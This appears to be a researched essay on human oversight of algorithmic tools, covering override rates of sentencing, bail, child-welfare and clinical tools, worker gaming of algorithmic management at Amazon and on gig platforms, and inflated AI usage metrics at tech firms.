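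### Whether ignoring a useless tool does harm

Ignoring a useless tool may seem harmless or even wise, and in Pennsylvania it may well have protected people. A pre-sentence report can take 60 days or longer. Low-risk defendants often face minor sentences, so waiting for a report could have kept some of them in jail longer than they would otherwise have been. One probation officer had feared "a flood of cases" that the department lacked the staff to handle, and was relieved when it never came. Pruss acknowledges that some activists who had fought the tool counted the weakened version as a victory.

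But even if every decision is as good as before, the claim that people are overseeing the tool becomes false. Pruss makes a related complaint about Pennsylvania, where the tool satisfies the lawmakers' order and so gives a false impression that the state has done something about mass incarceration and racial disparities. An insurer might assure its customers that an experienced handler weighs every AI recommendation. If the handlers don't read the recommendations, no one can notice when the tool starts to go wrong.

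The false claim does damage once someone relies on it. After three years without a serious complaint, the insurer might let the tool pay small claims automatically. Those years would have tested the handlers' judgement, and the insurer would have learned almost nothing about the tool's. A change of staff could have a similar effect. Judges often told Pruss that younger, less experienced colleagues might benefit more from the risk tool. If new judges began to follow it, its years of harmless operation would be no evidence that following it was safe.

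When workers ignore a tool, that can also be useful evidence if overseers find out and ask why. Over half of the judges said they would have preferred different information, such as how different sentences affect reoffending. The Commission could have asked judges what they wanted before it spent most of a decade on this tool, and their answers would have been a good starting point for a better one.

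Pruss goes further and argues that states should abolish tools that predict reoffending because they use scarce resources and have no significant effect on sentencing. The Pennsylvania evidence alone can't support this, since judges there didn't read the advice and their sentences reveal little about what good advice would do if judges read it. She also relies on studies from other states, where judges used the tools more but the effects were small and tended to fade. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* starts from similar evidence about bail and detention but attributes the problem to how courts introduced the tools, as advice that judges were free to ignore. To decide between these views, researchers would need to know in which cases the judge read and weighed the recommendation, which a form with a printed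 box doesn't show.

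## Overriding the tool's output

A handler can ignore the triage tool and leave little sign of it, but rejecting a recommendation creates a record. The insurer's override log might include the claim number, the route the tool recommended, the route the handler chose, the reason she picked from the menu and the time. It doesn't show which route was right, because nobody knows that for certain when the handler closes the file, and on many claims nobody ever finds out.

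Overseers still tend to treat overrides in the log as errors, because the log covers every claim on the same day, long before any audit or complaint. A quality manager who sees 590 overrides in a month of 10,000 claims could report that the tool is wrong about 6% of the time. She would be correct if handlers caught every mistake and rejected nothing else, or if the number of mistakes they missed happened to equal the number of good recommendations they rejected, but neither is likely.

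### What goes into an override rate

The override rate depends on the tool and on the people using it. Call the tool's error rate e, the share of wrong outputs that handlers override h, and the share of right outputs that they override f. Wrong outputs make up e of the total, and handlers override h of those, which contributes e·h. Right outputs make up the remaining 1 − e, and handlers override f of those, which contributes (1 − e)·f. The overall override rate, r, is the sum:

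r = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The share of overrides that mark real errors is e·h divided by r.

Suppose the triage tool is wrong on 5% of claims, and handlers override 80% of its wrong recommendations and 2% of its right ones. Out of 10,000 claims, 500 recommendations are wrong and handlers override 400 of them. They also override 190 of the 9,500 right ones. The override rate is therefore 5.9%, and 68% of the 590 overrides are of wrong recommendations. The other 32% are mistaken, even though these handlers are good at the job, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one.

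Now suppose a fifth of the staff, angry about planned job cuts, override half of the recommendations they see, whether right or wrong. If they handle a typical fifth of the claims, they override 50 of their 100 wrong recommendations and 950 of their 1,900 right ones. Their colleagues carry on as before and override 320 wrong recommendations and 152 right ones. The total is now 1,472 overrides, a rate of 14.7%, and only 25% of the overrides correct real errors. The tool's accuracy hasn't changed, but there are about two and a half times as many overrides as before, and the number of errors caught has fallen from 400 to 370.

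A tool that had got much worse could produce the same figure. If handlers were as careful as in the first case and the tool's error rate rose to 16.3%, the override rate would also be 14.7%, but 89% of the overrides would mark real errors. The insurer should then think about suspending the tool, whereas in the protest it should talk to its staff. The override rate depends on the tool's error rate and on how often handlers override right outputs and wrong ones. The manager knows only the override rate, so she can't tell which has happened unless someone measures how handlers treat both kinds of output. She could also miss a decline in the tool, because the override rate can stay flat if handlers become less willing to object as the tool gets worse.

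### Discernment and readiness to reject

The override rate depends on both how well a worker can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how much doubt she needs before she rejects one. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the mid-twentieth century for problems such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates these two factors.

In a simple model of overriding, each recommendation raises some doubt in the handler, and she overrides it when her doubt passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap because some good recommendations look odd and some bad ones look fine. Her discernment depends on how well her doubt separates the two groups, and her readiness to reject depends on where she sets the threshold. If she lowers it, she catches more errors but also rejects more good recommendations.

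In the simplest version of the theory, doubt follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. Discernment, which psychologists write as d′ ("d-prime"), is then z(h) − z(f), where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of the curve. For the careful handlers, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(2%) is −2.05, so d′ is about 2.9. For the protesters, h and f are both 50%, so d′ is zero.

Resistance may change only the threshold for overriding. Suppose no one overrides at random, but the whole staff is fed up with the tool and rejects anything slightly doubtful, so that f rises from 2% to 10%. If their discernment stays at 2.9, h rises to about 95%. The table compares this with the other cases.

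| What has happened | Tool's error rate (e) | Wrong outputs overridden (h) | Right outputs overridden (f) | Override rate (r) | Overrides that mark real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful handlers | 5% | 80% | 2% | 5.9% | 68% |
| All handlers readier to reject | 5% | 95% | 10% | 14.2% | 33% |
| A fifth of handlers override half of everything | 5% | 74% | 11.6% | 14.7% | 25% |
| Tool gets worse, handlers still careful | 16.3% | 80% | 2% | 14.7% | 89% |

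The fed-up handlers miss only about 27 of the 500 errors, whereas the careful ones miss 100, but the fed-up handlers also send about 950 claims down the wrong route. Their bad mood might still help the insurer if the insurer cares far more about missed fraud than about needless delays. The random protesters do worse on both measures. They can presumably still recognise a bad recommendation, but their clicks no longer reflect this, so a d′ of zero in the log is poor evidence that they can't.

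Bail decisions provide good evidence that people who override an algorithm equally often can differ greatly in how well they do it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city, where an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be rearrested before trial and recommends release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including about 12% of those to release and over half of those to detain.

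The researchers separated skill from leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who wants to release more people but agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier will do exactly as well as the algorithm on this test, while one who ranks defendants differently will do better or worse. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it using the nearly random assignment of judges to cases.

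"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have. The other 10% beat the algorithm. Both groups overrode it at similar rates, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an overseer could not have used the log alone to identify the judges worth learning from.

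The difference seems to lie in how the judges used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the unskilled ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Unskilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about a different defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Ranking the judges assumes that they are all trying to prevent the same misconduct, as the law in that city requires, but the results changed little when the researchers defined misconduct differently.

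People's willingness to override a tool can also change without making decisions more accurate. In a follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The drop in overrides during the campaign could have been mistaken for growing trust in the algorithm, but the more likely cause was the judges' fear of voters.

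### Justified overrides in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had better grounds for many of their overrides. They answer a child-welfare hotline and decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to predict how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. It converts each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the report for "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

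For some time the tool displayed wrong scores because faulty database queries returned zeros in place of real information about families. The county disclosed the fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with what the screeners did. The fault offered a rare chance to see how people treat bad outputs in real work, since it would be unethical to feed false scores to a child-abuse hotline as an experiment.

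Screeners overrode the tool by declining to investigate 34% of all flagged reports and 43% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The investigations largely supported their decisions. More than half of the families they sent for investigation whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

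This shows real discernment, though it looks modest on the mandatory flags, where screeners still followed more than half of the mistaken ones. Needing a supervisor's approval to override may have deterred some of them. "Mistaken" here means only that the tool had miscalculated the score. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a family, so some overrides of flags counted as correct may also have been good decisions.

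A bigger weakness is that the faults were not random. Families with missing records may have differed from others in ways that the screeners responded to without noticing anything wrong with the score. In a later paper with nearly the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) adjusted for the month, the type of allegation and the individual screener. They reached the same broad conclusion, but found that screeners had a slight tendency to follow the tool too readily when closing a report required a supervisor's approval.

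The screeners also had advantages that other workers may lack. They could look up the original records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a case study of child-abuse hotline screening, suggests that this experience matters, because it found that newer workers' decisions stayed closer to the scores than those of senior workers who had done the job without scores. As senior staff leave, the override rate may therefore fall even if the tool hasn't improved, and managers could mistake the loss of expertise for better accuracy.

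Overrides also narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had simply followed the scores. The scores alone would have sent 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children for investigation, a gap of 17.9 points. The screeners, using the tool, sent 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. Some of the difference came from the screeners' views about what was relevant. One screener, quoted in a research lab's summary of the work, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), thought a prison term from ten years earlier had no bearing on the present.

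It is much less clear whether the overrides made decisions more accurate. The researchers first calculated that the tool alone would have been 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the screeners. After the county sent them a corrected dataset, they found that the tool would have been 2 points less accurate, and they withdrew any firm conclusion about which was better. They also point out that screeners were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool, so it is unfair to score them on the outcomes it predicts.

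The screeners may mainly have stopped the tool from widening the existing racial gap, rather than shrinking it. On the corrected figures, the gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 after. Fogliato and colleagues also found no significant change in disparities after the tool arrived. Rittenhouse (2026), however, found that introducing the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children in both screening and removals from home. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child-protection tool, also reports smaller racial disparities in investigations of children with low risk scores. The tool could therefore have helped even though following it blindly would have done harm.

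### Selective overrides in Kentucky and Virginia

Judges' discretion worked against Black defendants in Kentucky. Judges there already received each defendant's predicted risk of missing court or being rearrested, rated low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to set money bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail, for anyone at low or moderate risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) analysed 142,089 cases, using high-risk cases as a comparison group because they got no recommendation.

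Before the change, judges spared about 31% of defendants money bail. The recommendation raised that share by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had been about equally likely to avoid money bail until then. Afterwards, white defendants in these groups were about 10 points more likely to avoid it than Black defendants, although the state had given judges the same recommendation for everyone.

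Albright found that the racial gap arose mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less for everybody. For every 10-point increase in the share of Black defendants before a judge, the judge's response to the reform was about 4 points weaker. The gap shrank by three quarters after allowing for each judge's overall response, so only a small part of it came from individual judges overriding the recommendation more often for Black defendants. The harm to Black defendants was the same whatever the cause, but retraining judges to treat the people in front of them equally would have done little to repair it.

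Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone on official advice can share the blame if that person commits a crime. This protection may be weaker in racially mixed counties, but the evidence for that is thin. The link with the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural.

Stronger evidence supports the idea that advice can change readiness to reject without changing what anyone knows. Most Kentucky judges were using the risk predictions before the reform, and in a 2025 revision of the paper, Albright estimated that they had consulted them in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself still raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

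Virginia's judges rejected their tool's advice even more often. In the early 2000s the state began scoring nonviolent offenders and recommending that those at low risk avoid jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that only 44% of the people with that recommendation avoided being locked up. Unlike the Pennsylvania judges whom Pruss interviewed, these judges were paying attention to the tool. Defendants who scored just low enough for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it.

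The researchers tested whether judges overrode the tool because they could see risks that it missed. They built a second risk score from older court data and found that it didn't predict the overrides. This is some evidence against the judges' skill at predicting risk, although a score built from court records can't capture everything a judge notices in court.

Leniency toward young defendants explained more of the overrides. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to keep defendants under 23 out of jail than older defendants with the same risk score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines. The tool adds risk points for youth because young people reoffend more, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 15 percentage points relative to that of older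 defendants, compared with an actual rise of 4 percentage points.

Among defendants with the highest risk scores, judges were also about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants than white ones with similar scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no clear change in racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the tool. Forcing judges to comply would not obviously have been fairer, since Black defendants had higher scores to begin with. In the 2024 published version, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict compliance would have meant less incarceration overall but harsher sentences for the young. People could therefore disagree about which overrides were errors, depending on whether they care more about reducing incarceration or about leniency for young defendants.

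### Alerts that clinicians dismiss by habit

Prescribing software in hospitals produces a different kind of override. It warns doctors about allergies, high doses and drugs that interact badly, often when the doctor already knows about the problem or the risk is trivial. Many doctors come to dismiss the warnings out of habit, and overseers learn as little from these dismissals as they do from blanket approval.

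A high override rate does not by itself show that doctors have stopped reading alerts. Suppose software issues 1,000 alerts, of which 900 are unnecessary. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would override 90% of them, and so would a doctor who dismissed nine in ten without reading them.

Hospitals can ask pharmacists or other doctors to review whether overrides were appropriate, but the result can mislead. The careless doctor in this example dismisses 810 unnecessary alerts and 90 important ones. Reviewers would judge 90% of her overrides appropriate, even though she dismissed 90 of the 100 alerts that mattered. Her score is high only because most of the software's alerts were unnecessary. Whenever a worker overrides right and wrong outputs at the same rate, the share of overrides judged appropriate equals the share of outputs that were wrong.

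Reviewers could avoid this trap by also checking the alerts that doctors accepted. If 90% of those were unnecessary too, the doctors were not separating necessary alerts from unnecessary ones. The same check would expose the insurer's workers who rejected recommendations at random in protest, because the recommendations they accepted would be wrong as often as the ones they rejected.

### Pricing and stock decisions in business

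Companies often let managers change prices or orders that software proposes. These overrides can be judged by their effect on profits and sales, which makes them easier to assess than sentencing decisions, but the evidence is still mixed. Fogliato and colleagues' review of earlier research cites several studies in which overrides of centralised pricing and ordering systems reduced overall performance. One was a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha on merchants in the automotive industry who could overrule the software. It led them to suggest that companies reconsider how much discretion managers should have. But they also found that the effect of overrides differed between groups of decisions, so some overrides can be worth keeping even if overrides reduce performance on average.

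Van Donselaar and colleagues' work on store orders shows why some overrides are worth keeping. Store managers took account of the cost of handling goods inside the shop, which the ordering software left out. For instance, a manager might bring a delivery forward to a quiet day so that staff have time to fill the shelves. An analyst who compares her order only with the software's target will count this as a mistake, even if it saves the shop money. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer found that people play a similar role in business-to-business sales, where a quote may have unusual features that a pricing model doesn't include.

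Researchers have also used records of workers' deviations to get them to follow software's advice more often. This helps only if the deviations were mistakes, and sometimes an employer should want people to follow advice selectively. In an online experiment, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, gave participants 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and advice from different algorithms. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were unsure. They outperformed both unaided participants and the best algorithm working alone. An employer that tried to minimize overrides might have rejected that design.

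Nobody can tell from these override rates alone whether the people or the software were at fault. The bail judges overrode 18% of recommendations, and most of them made decisions worse by doing so. Allegheny's screeners overrode 34% of the tool's flags, and were more likely to do so when the flag was a mistake. Virginia's judges overrode 56% of recommendations for leniency, for reasons that included mercy and unequal treatment. If the insurer's rate jumps from 6% to 15%, the manager has good reason to check a sample of claims, including some where nobody overrode the tool, to find out which recommendations were wrong.

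## Gaming systems that measure workers

People who work under algorithmic management usually can't reject the software's assessment of them the way claims handlers, judges and call screeners can reject a recommendation, but they can often change the data behind it. A warehouse picker can make her scanner show that she worked faster than she did, and a freelancer can get a five-star rating for a failed project. Managers who rely on these scores then think the work was better than it was.

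### How software directs, evaluates and disciplines

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research from several disciplines on how employers use algorithms to control workers. It builds on Richard Edwards's 1979 argument that employers control work by directing it, evaluating it and disciplining the people who do it. Software can do each of these in two ways, and Kellogg and colleagues call the six methods the "6 Rs".

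| Function | Methods | Example from a delivery app |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Restricting and recommending | The app hides the customer's address until the courier accepts the order, then suggests a route |
| Evaluation | Recording and rating | The app logs the time of each delivery and collects customers' scores |
| Discipline | Replacing and rewarding | The app blocks couriers with low scores and pays bonuses to those with high ones |

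Assembly lines and company rulebooks controlled workers long before computers did. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms can go further because they cover more of what workers do, respond instantly, interact with workers and are hard to understand from outside.

"Algorithms at Work" calls workers' resistance to algorithmic control "algoactivism". The term covers private workarounds, organising on platforms, public argument and lawsuits, and only some of these damage the data. For example, a driver who pays friends to book rides with him adds false records, but suing over a rating formula leaves the ratings unchanged.

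An employer that wants to know how well a picker works usually measures a proxy, such as scans per hour, because this costs less than observing the work directly. Workers learn what the proxy is, because their pay or job depends on it, and find ways to raise it that take less effort than working faster. The number then rises more than their performance does, as Goodhart's law predicts. A supervisor checking the software will often look at its dashboard, which shows the same inflated number.

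Keeping the formula secret doesn't reliably stop workers from gaming it. *Covert Resistance Against Algorithmic Control on Online Labor Platforms* (Jiang, 2023) reviews 30 studies. In half of them, workers first studied how the algorithm behaved, by trial and error or by comparing notes in online forums.

### Games in Amazon warehouses

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how Amazon's American warehouse workers deal with the software that times them. Over two years, Cheon followed three online communities run by the workers and interviewed 16 members, who came from different warehouses in 12 states. They had worked as packers, stowers (who put goods on shelves) and pickers (who take them off), and none was a manager.

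Cheon had no direct access to the warehouses, so the study depends on what workers told her and what they told each other in forums. Many people she approached refused to talk. Some cited non-disclosure agreements or exhaustion, and others suspected she worked for Amazon. Forum members may also know more tricks than their colleagues. The study is therefore good evidence of the kinds of gaming that exist, but not of how common they are.

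Workers scan their badges at the start of a shift, then scan items, shelves and containers throughout it. The software calculates each person's rate, the number of items handled per hour, and records long gaps between scans as "time off task". Forum members said Amazon expected new pickers to handle over 200 items an hour, and 420 in peak season. Workers who miss their target rate can lose their jobs.

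Workers call their ways of dealing with these systems "tricks". Some change which work a person gets. For example, a picker might get the software to give a slow, spread-out route to someone else, or a worker might handle many small items first to make up for bulky ones later. Others separate scanning from the physical work, so the scanner records a burst of very fast tasks. Workers also stretch their breaks by staying within the gap the software allows, or by asking a neighbour to scan an item for them. One interviewee knew of people who had faked their location to clock in before they arrived.

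These tricks mislead managers to different degrees. A stower who scans ten copies of a book and then shelves them in one pile has done the job and probably saved time. The log is wrong only about how long each copy took. When a neighbour scans for a stower who is away, the log is more misleading, because it shows the absent stower working.

Swapping routes can mislead managers even though every item still gets picked. Suppose two equally capable pickers each collect 240 items an hour on compact routes and 160 on spread-out ones. If they share the routes evenly, both average 200. If one gets only compact routes, her rate rises to 240 and her colleague's falls to 160. Together they still pick 400 items an hour, but the software shows one working 50% faster than the other. Their manager might discipline the slower one, or raise everyone's target to 220, which neither could reach on a fair mix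 of routes.

The records can also make workers look less productive than they are. Interviewees described scanners that logged them out mid-task and conveyor breakdowns that lowered their figures. The software recorded one worker as on break for an hour when they were working. Some tricks may only restore the credit that workers lost to such faults.

Managers can correct these errors, but workers said it helped to be on good terms with the manager. One worker said that managers hid hours in the system to protect their own productivity figures. If so, senior managers are reading numbers that both workers and their direct managers have adjusted.

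Cheon and Erickson explain the tricks with an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, whose 1979 book *Manufacturing Consent* describes his time on a factory floor. Workers there made a game of beating their quota, which they called "making out". The game relieved their boredom and gave them a sense of control, but it also led them to produce more for the company. Most of the Amazon tricks also combine consent with resistance, because workers accept the target but deceive the tracking system to meet it. Some workers quietly break a rule while keeping up their rate, for instance by sitting on a case of water. Others refuse to play, and hide in the restroom or clock in without being there.

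"Consent" may be too strong a word for people who could be dismissed for missing a target. But the finding still matters to anyone overseeing the software. Workers who resent the software may still achieve high rates, so those rates are weak evidence that the targets are reasonable.

Workers' incentives also determine which way the numbers are wrong. Roy's drill operators had reason to make their work look slow, while Amazon's workers have more reason to make it look fast.

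### Ratings on ride-hailing and freelance platforms

On many labour platforms, customers do much of the evaluating. *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* (Cameron and Rahman, 2022) compares a ride-hailing service with a marketplace for skilled freelancers, given the pseudonyms RideHail and FindWork. Cameron and Rahman interviewed 63 drivers, held 77 interviews with freelancers and customers, worked on the platforms themselves and read the messages from 200 freelance projects.

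Workers were most able to resist before a job began, because customers could not yet rate them. Drivers phoned passengers before picking them up and cancelled on those who sounded rude. Some freelancers refused to start without a promise of five stars. During the job, workers needed the customer to cooperate, or at least not notice, in order to resist. Afterwards, they could do little except dispute a rating, which they rarely expected to work.

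One freelancer could not finish an Android app he had agreed to build, and the customer threatened him with a bad rating. He refunded some of his pay but withheld the partial source code until she gave him five stars. Future customers who searched for highly rated developers would have seen a perfect score for a failed project.

Freelancers could also multiply a good rating by dividing one project into several contracts. Suppose one customer would give a freelancer five stars and another would give her three, for an average of 4.0. If the first customer agrees to split the project into five contracts and give each five stars, her average rises to about 4.7, and her profile shows six completed projects instead of two.

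RideHail made its own data worse by penalising drivers who cancelled rides. Some drivers who didn't want to take a ride persuaded the passenger to cancel it, especially at airports, where drivers had waited in long queues. RideHail then recorded the cancellation as the passenger's choice. An analyst could easily conclude that airport passengers often change their minds, when in fact drivers found the trips unprofitable. Without the penalty, more drivers might have cancelled the rides themselves, and the record would have been accurate.

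Workers defended this conduct by saying that ratings were arbitrary, which was partly true. A driver who avoids an angry passenger may prevent a rating that reflects the passenger's mood more than the driving. But the same tactics prevent low ratings that workers deserve. When a freelancer cancels a contract and refunds the client to avoid a bad review, the platform loses the review whether or not it would have been fair.

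Some gaming may not help the worker. Drivers who expected one star from a passenger gave the passenger one star first, believing that RideHail would then discount both ratings. They could not know whether it would, and the platform collected a low rating of a passenger who might have done nothing wrong.

Jiang's review separates workers who influence the data an algorithm collects from those who contest its instructions. A driver who declines a ride or ignores the suggested route is contesting an instruction, as is a claims handler who overrides the triage tool. The platform can see the disagreement and learn from it. Jiang notes that drivers sometimes find better routes than the software does, which helps both the platform and the passenger. Influencing the data harms oversight more because it hides the disagreement.

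Jiang also found that workers resisted because of unfairness, pressure, low pay, a lack of privacy or control, technical faults and rules they couldn't understand. Eighteen of the 30 studies were about ride-hailing, and over 80% used qualitative methods, so the review can't show how much of a platform's data is false.

*How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, a study of Uber drivers, found that workers differ in their ability to use knowledge of the algorithm, options in the market and ways to make themselves heard. Lowering every driver's score by the same small amount would therefore still leave skilled gamers ahead, and it would punish drivers who had not gamed the system.

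### How delivery platforms respond

Cameron and Rahman could not find out what the platforms knew about these tactics. In *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) studied this question through 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms.

The managers said they often discovered gaming by chance, and one said problems were very hard to spot within a week or two. They looked for oddities in the data, such as a courier who completed an unusual number of orders in a short time. A tactic that produces normal-looking data could therefore go undetected indefinitely.

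Managers who noticed suspicious behaviour had to decide whether it was gaming, fraud or industrial action, and whether it was worth stopping. One thought a healthy business would have less than 1% fraud. Another said that in 2015 and 2016 his company knew about a lot of fraud but ignored it because the business was growing. A manager who had worked on fraud described constant friction with country heads, whose targets rewarded growth. These accounts suggest that supervisors may tolerate false data when it makes their own results look better.

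When platforms did act, they mostly responded to tactics that had already appeared instead of anticipating them. After couriers learned to reject orders until the fee rose, one platform capped fees at £45. It also introduced a two-digit code for confirming deliveries, because some couriers had marked meals as delivered and kept them. A manager said that wider use of the code cut such cases to a tenth of their earlier rate. This is the company's own figure, but the improvement is plausible because the code adds evidence from the customer, which closer tracking of the courier would not have provided.

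These measures also burden honest couriers. Entering codes takes time, the fee cap limits what everyone can earn, and couriers who have never faked their location now face more intrusive tracking. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that couriers who exploit loopholes end up doing unpaid testing and debugging for the system that controls them. Several managers expected workers to keep finding new loopholes as old ones closed.

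Closing a loophole can also remove useful information. Couriers who rejected orders until the fee rose showed the platform that they thought the original fee was too low. After the cap, the fees looked more orderly, but the couriers might have been just as dissatisfied.

A strike makes the grievance much clearer. One manager said that no automated system could fix a strike, so the company had to understand what was happening. Some platforms talked to couriers' representatives. But strikes did not necessarily give couriers much power. Another manager called the cost of one strike before Valentine's Day "peanuts", putting it at about 13,000 (he gave no currency).

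### When hiding from surveillance leads to more of it

Workers who try to avoid monitoring can give managers a reason to increase it. Anteby and Chan (2018), in *A Self-Fulfilling Cycle of Coercive Surveillance*, found this pattern among security screeners at American airports. The Transportation Security Administration had installed cameras at checkpoints after passengers complained of missing belongings, more than 7,000 times in 2009 alone. The research drew on interviews with 89 employees and their managers, according to Boston University's *I spy with my camera eye*.

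The screeners felt that managers were always watching them but never noticed them as individuals. Curtis Chan of Boston College explains that they believed managers were looking for misconduct and would overlook a kindness to a stressed passenger. They responded by hiding from the cameras, taking longer breaks and lingering in restrooms. Managers found this suspicious and used it to justify more surveillance, which gave the screeners more reason to hide.

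Hiding from the cameras also becomes weaker evidence of wrongdoing as more honest people do it. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 screeners steal and that all 20 hide. If 5% of the 980 honest screeners also hide, 69 people are hiding and 29% of them are thieves. If resentment raises that 5% to 30%, 314 people are hiding and 6% of them are thieves. A manager who sees more than four times as many people hiding might conclude that theft has increased, although it hasn't changed.

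The cameras used no algorithm, but a similar cycle could develop wherever managers treat missing data as a sign of guilt. Anteby and Chan don't claim that the cycle explains all workplace surveillance. Cheap technology and managers' desire for control also contribute, and how much each one matters can't be determined from interviews.

### What carries over to people who check AI

Some of this evidence applies directly to ordinary employees. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a paper on how workers resist surveillance, notes that algorithmic management began in gig work but is now common in traditional workplaces. It is less clear how well the evidence applies to professionals who check AI outputs, such as radiologists or the insurer's claims handlers.

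A picker has an obvious reason to inflate her scans, because they determine her own score. A handler's overrides are meant to assess the triage tool, so she may gain nothing by distorting them unless her employer also uses them to judge her. Gaming is therefore most likely where professionals have hourly quotas, limits on overrides or targets for using AI.

Professionals also have more discretion. Cameron and Rahman found that RideHail could define good work precisely and punish departures from it, while FindWork's more complex projects gave freelancers more chances to negotiate. These negotiations were hard to police because many were legitimate. A claims handler who processes a claim in an unusual way can likewise give a plausible reason, and her manager may be unable to tell whether it is the real one.

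Workers with more discretion may also not need elaborate tricks. Jiang points out that platform workers can't avoid the algorithm for long without giving up the work, whereas Pennsylvania's judges could ignore their risk tool. Cheon and Erickson similarly note that journalists, legal professionals and police officers can change what goes into a system or block it, while warehouse workers lack that access and have to deceive the system instead.

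Fear of dismissal probably also matters. A platform can block a courier automatically, but traditional employers usually have grievance and disciplinary procedures, as Dasgupta and colleagues note. Professionals who can object safely have less need to resist in secret. The layoff plans in Writer's 2026 survey suggest this protection may be weakening.

Cameron and Rahman expect managers in traditional workplaces to notice more gaming because they supervise people directly. The Amazon interviews are a reason to be cautious about that expectation, because supervisors there were present every day and, according to one worker, altered the records themselves.

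The platform and warehouse studies are good evidence that people learn to work around measures that threaten their income, but weak evidence of how often professionals do it. None compared recorded performance with an independent count of the work. Gaming by professionals could be harder to spot, because a handler who accepts a doubtful recommendation to protect her hourly count leaves a record that looks normal.

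## Inflated, faked and hidden AI use

Warehouse pickers game the rate that their scanners record. In 2026, software engineers at several large technology companies gamed the measures of how much AI they used. Other workers hid their AI use.

Both habits make usage logs inaccurate. Overseers use these logs to estimate exposure, meaning how many tasks or customers the AI has affected, and divide reported incidents by logged uses to get an incident rate. They may also send auditors to the teams with the most logged use. Inaccurate logs can therefore distort both figures and send auditors to the wrong teams, even when every incident report is accurate.

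### Tokenmaxxing at Amazon and Meta

Companies often measure AI use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters and that a prompt of one or two sentences takes about 30 tokens (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). An AI agent uses far more because it works through many steps, and one person can leave several running for hours. "Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible to look productive or keen on AI.

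Amazon aimed to have over 80% of its developers using AI every week. A group of employees built KiroRank, a leaderboard that scored staff on their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI platform for developers. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) describes how some employees then gave agents unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking, and Amazon had to pay for the computing. Employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, and one said they did it after managers told them they weren't using AI enough.

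Amazon had told employees that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times that they thought managers watched it anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon says KiroRank was a test version that only some employees used, so the ranking was probably not the only cause of the padding. The weekly target and pressure from managers could have caused it without the ranking.

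A weekly target and a ranking would distort the logs differently. A developer can meet the target with one pointless prompt, which inflates the number of users but adds little to the volume of use. A ranking sets no upper limit on use, so a few competitive people can inflate the volume enormously.

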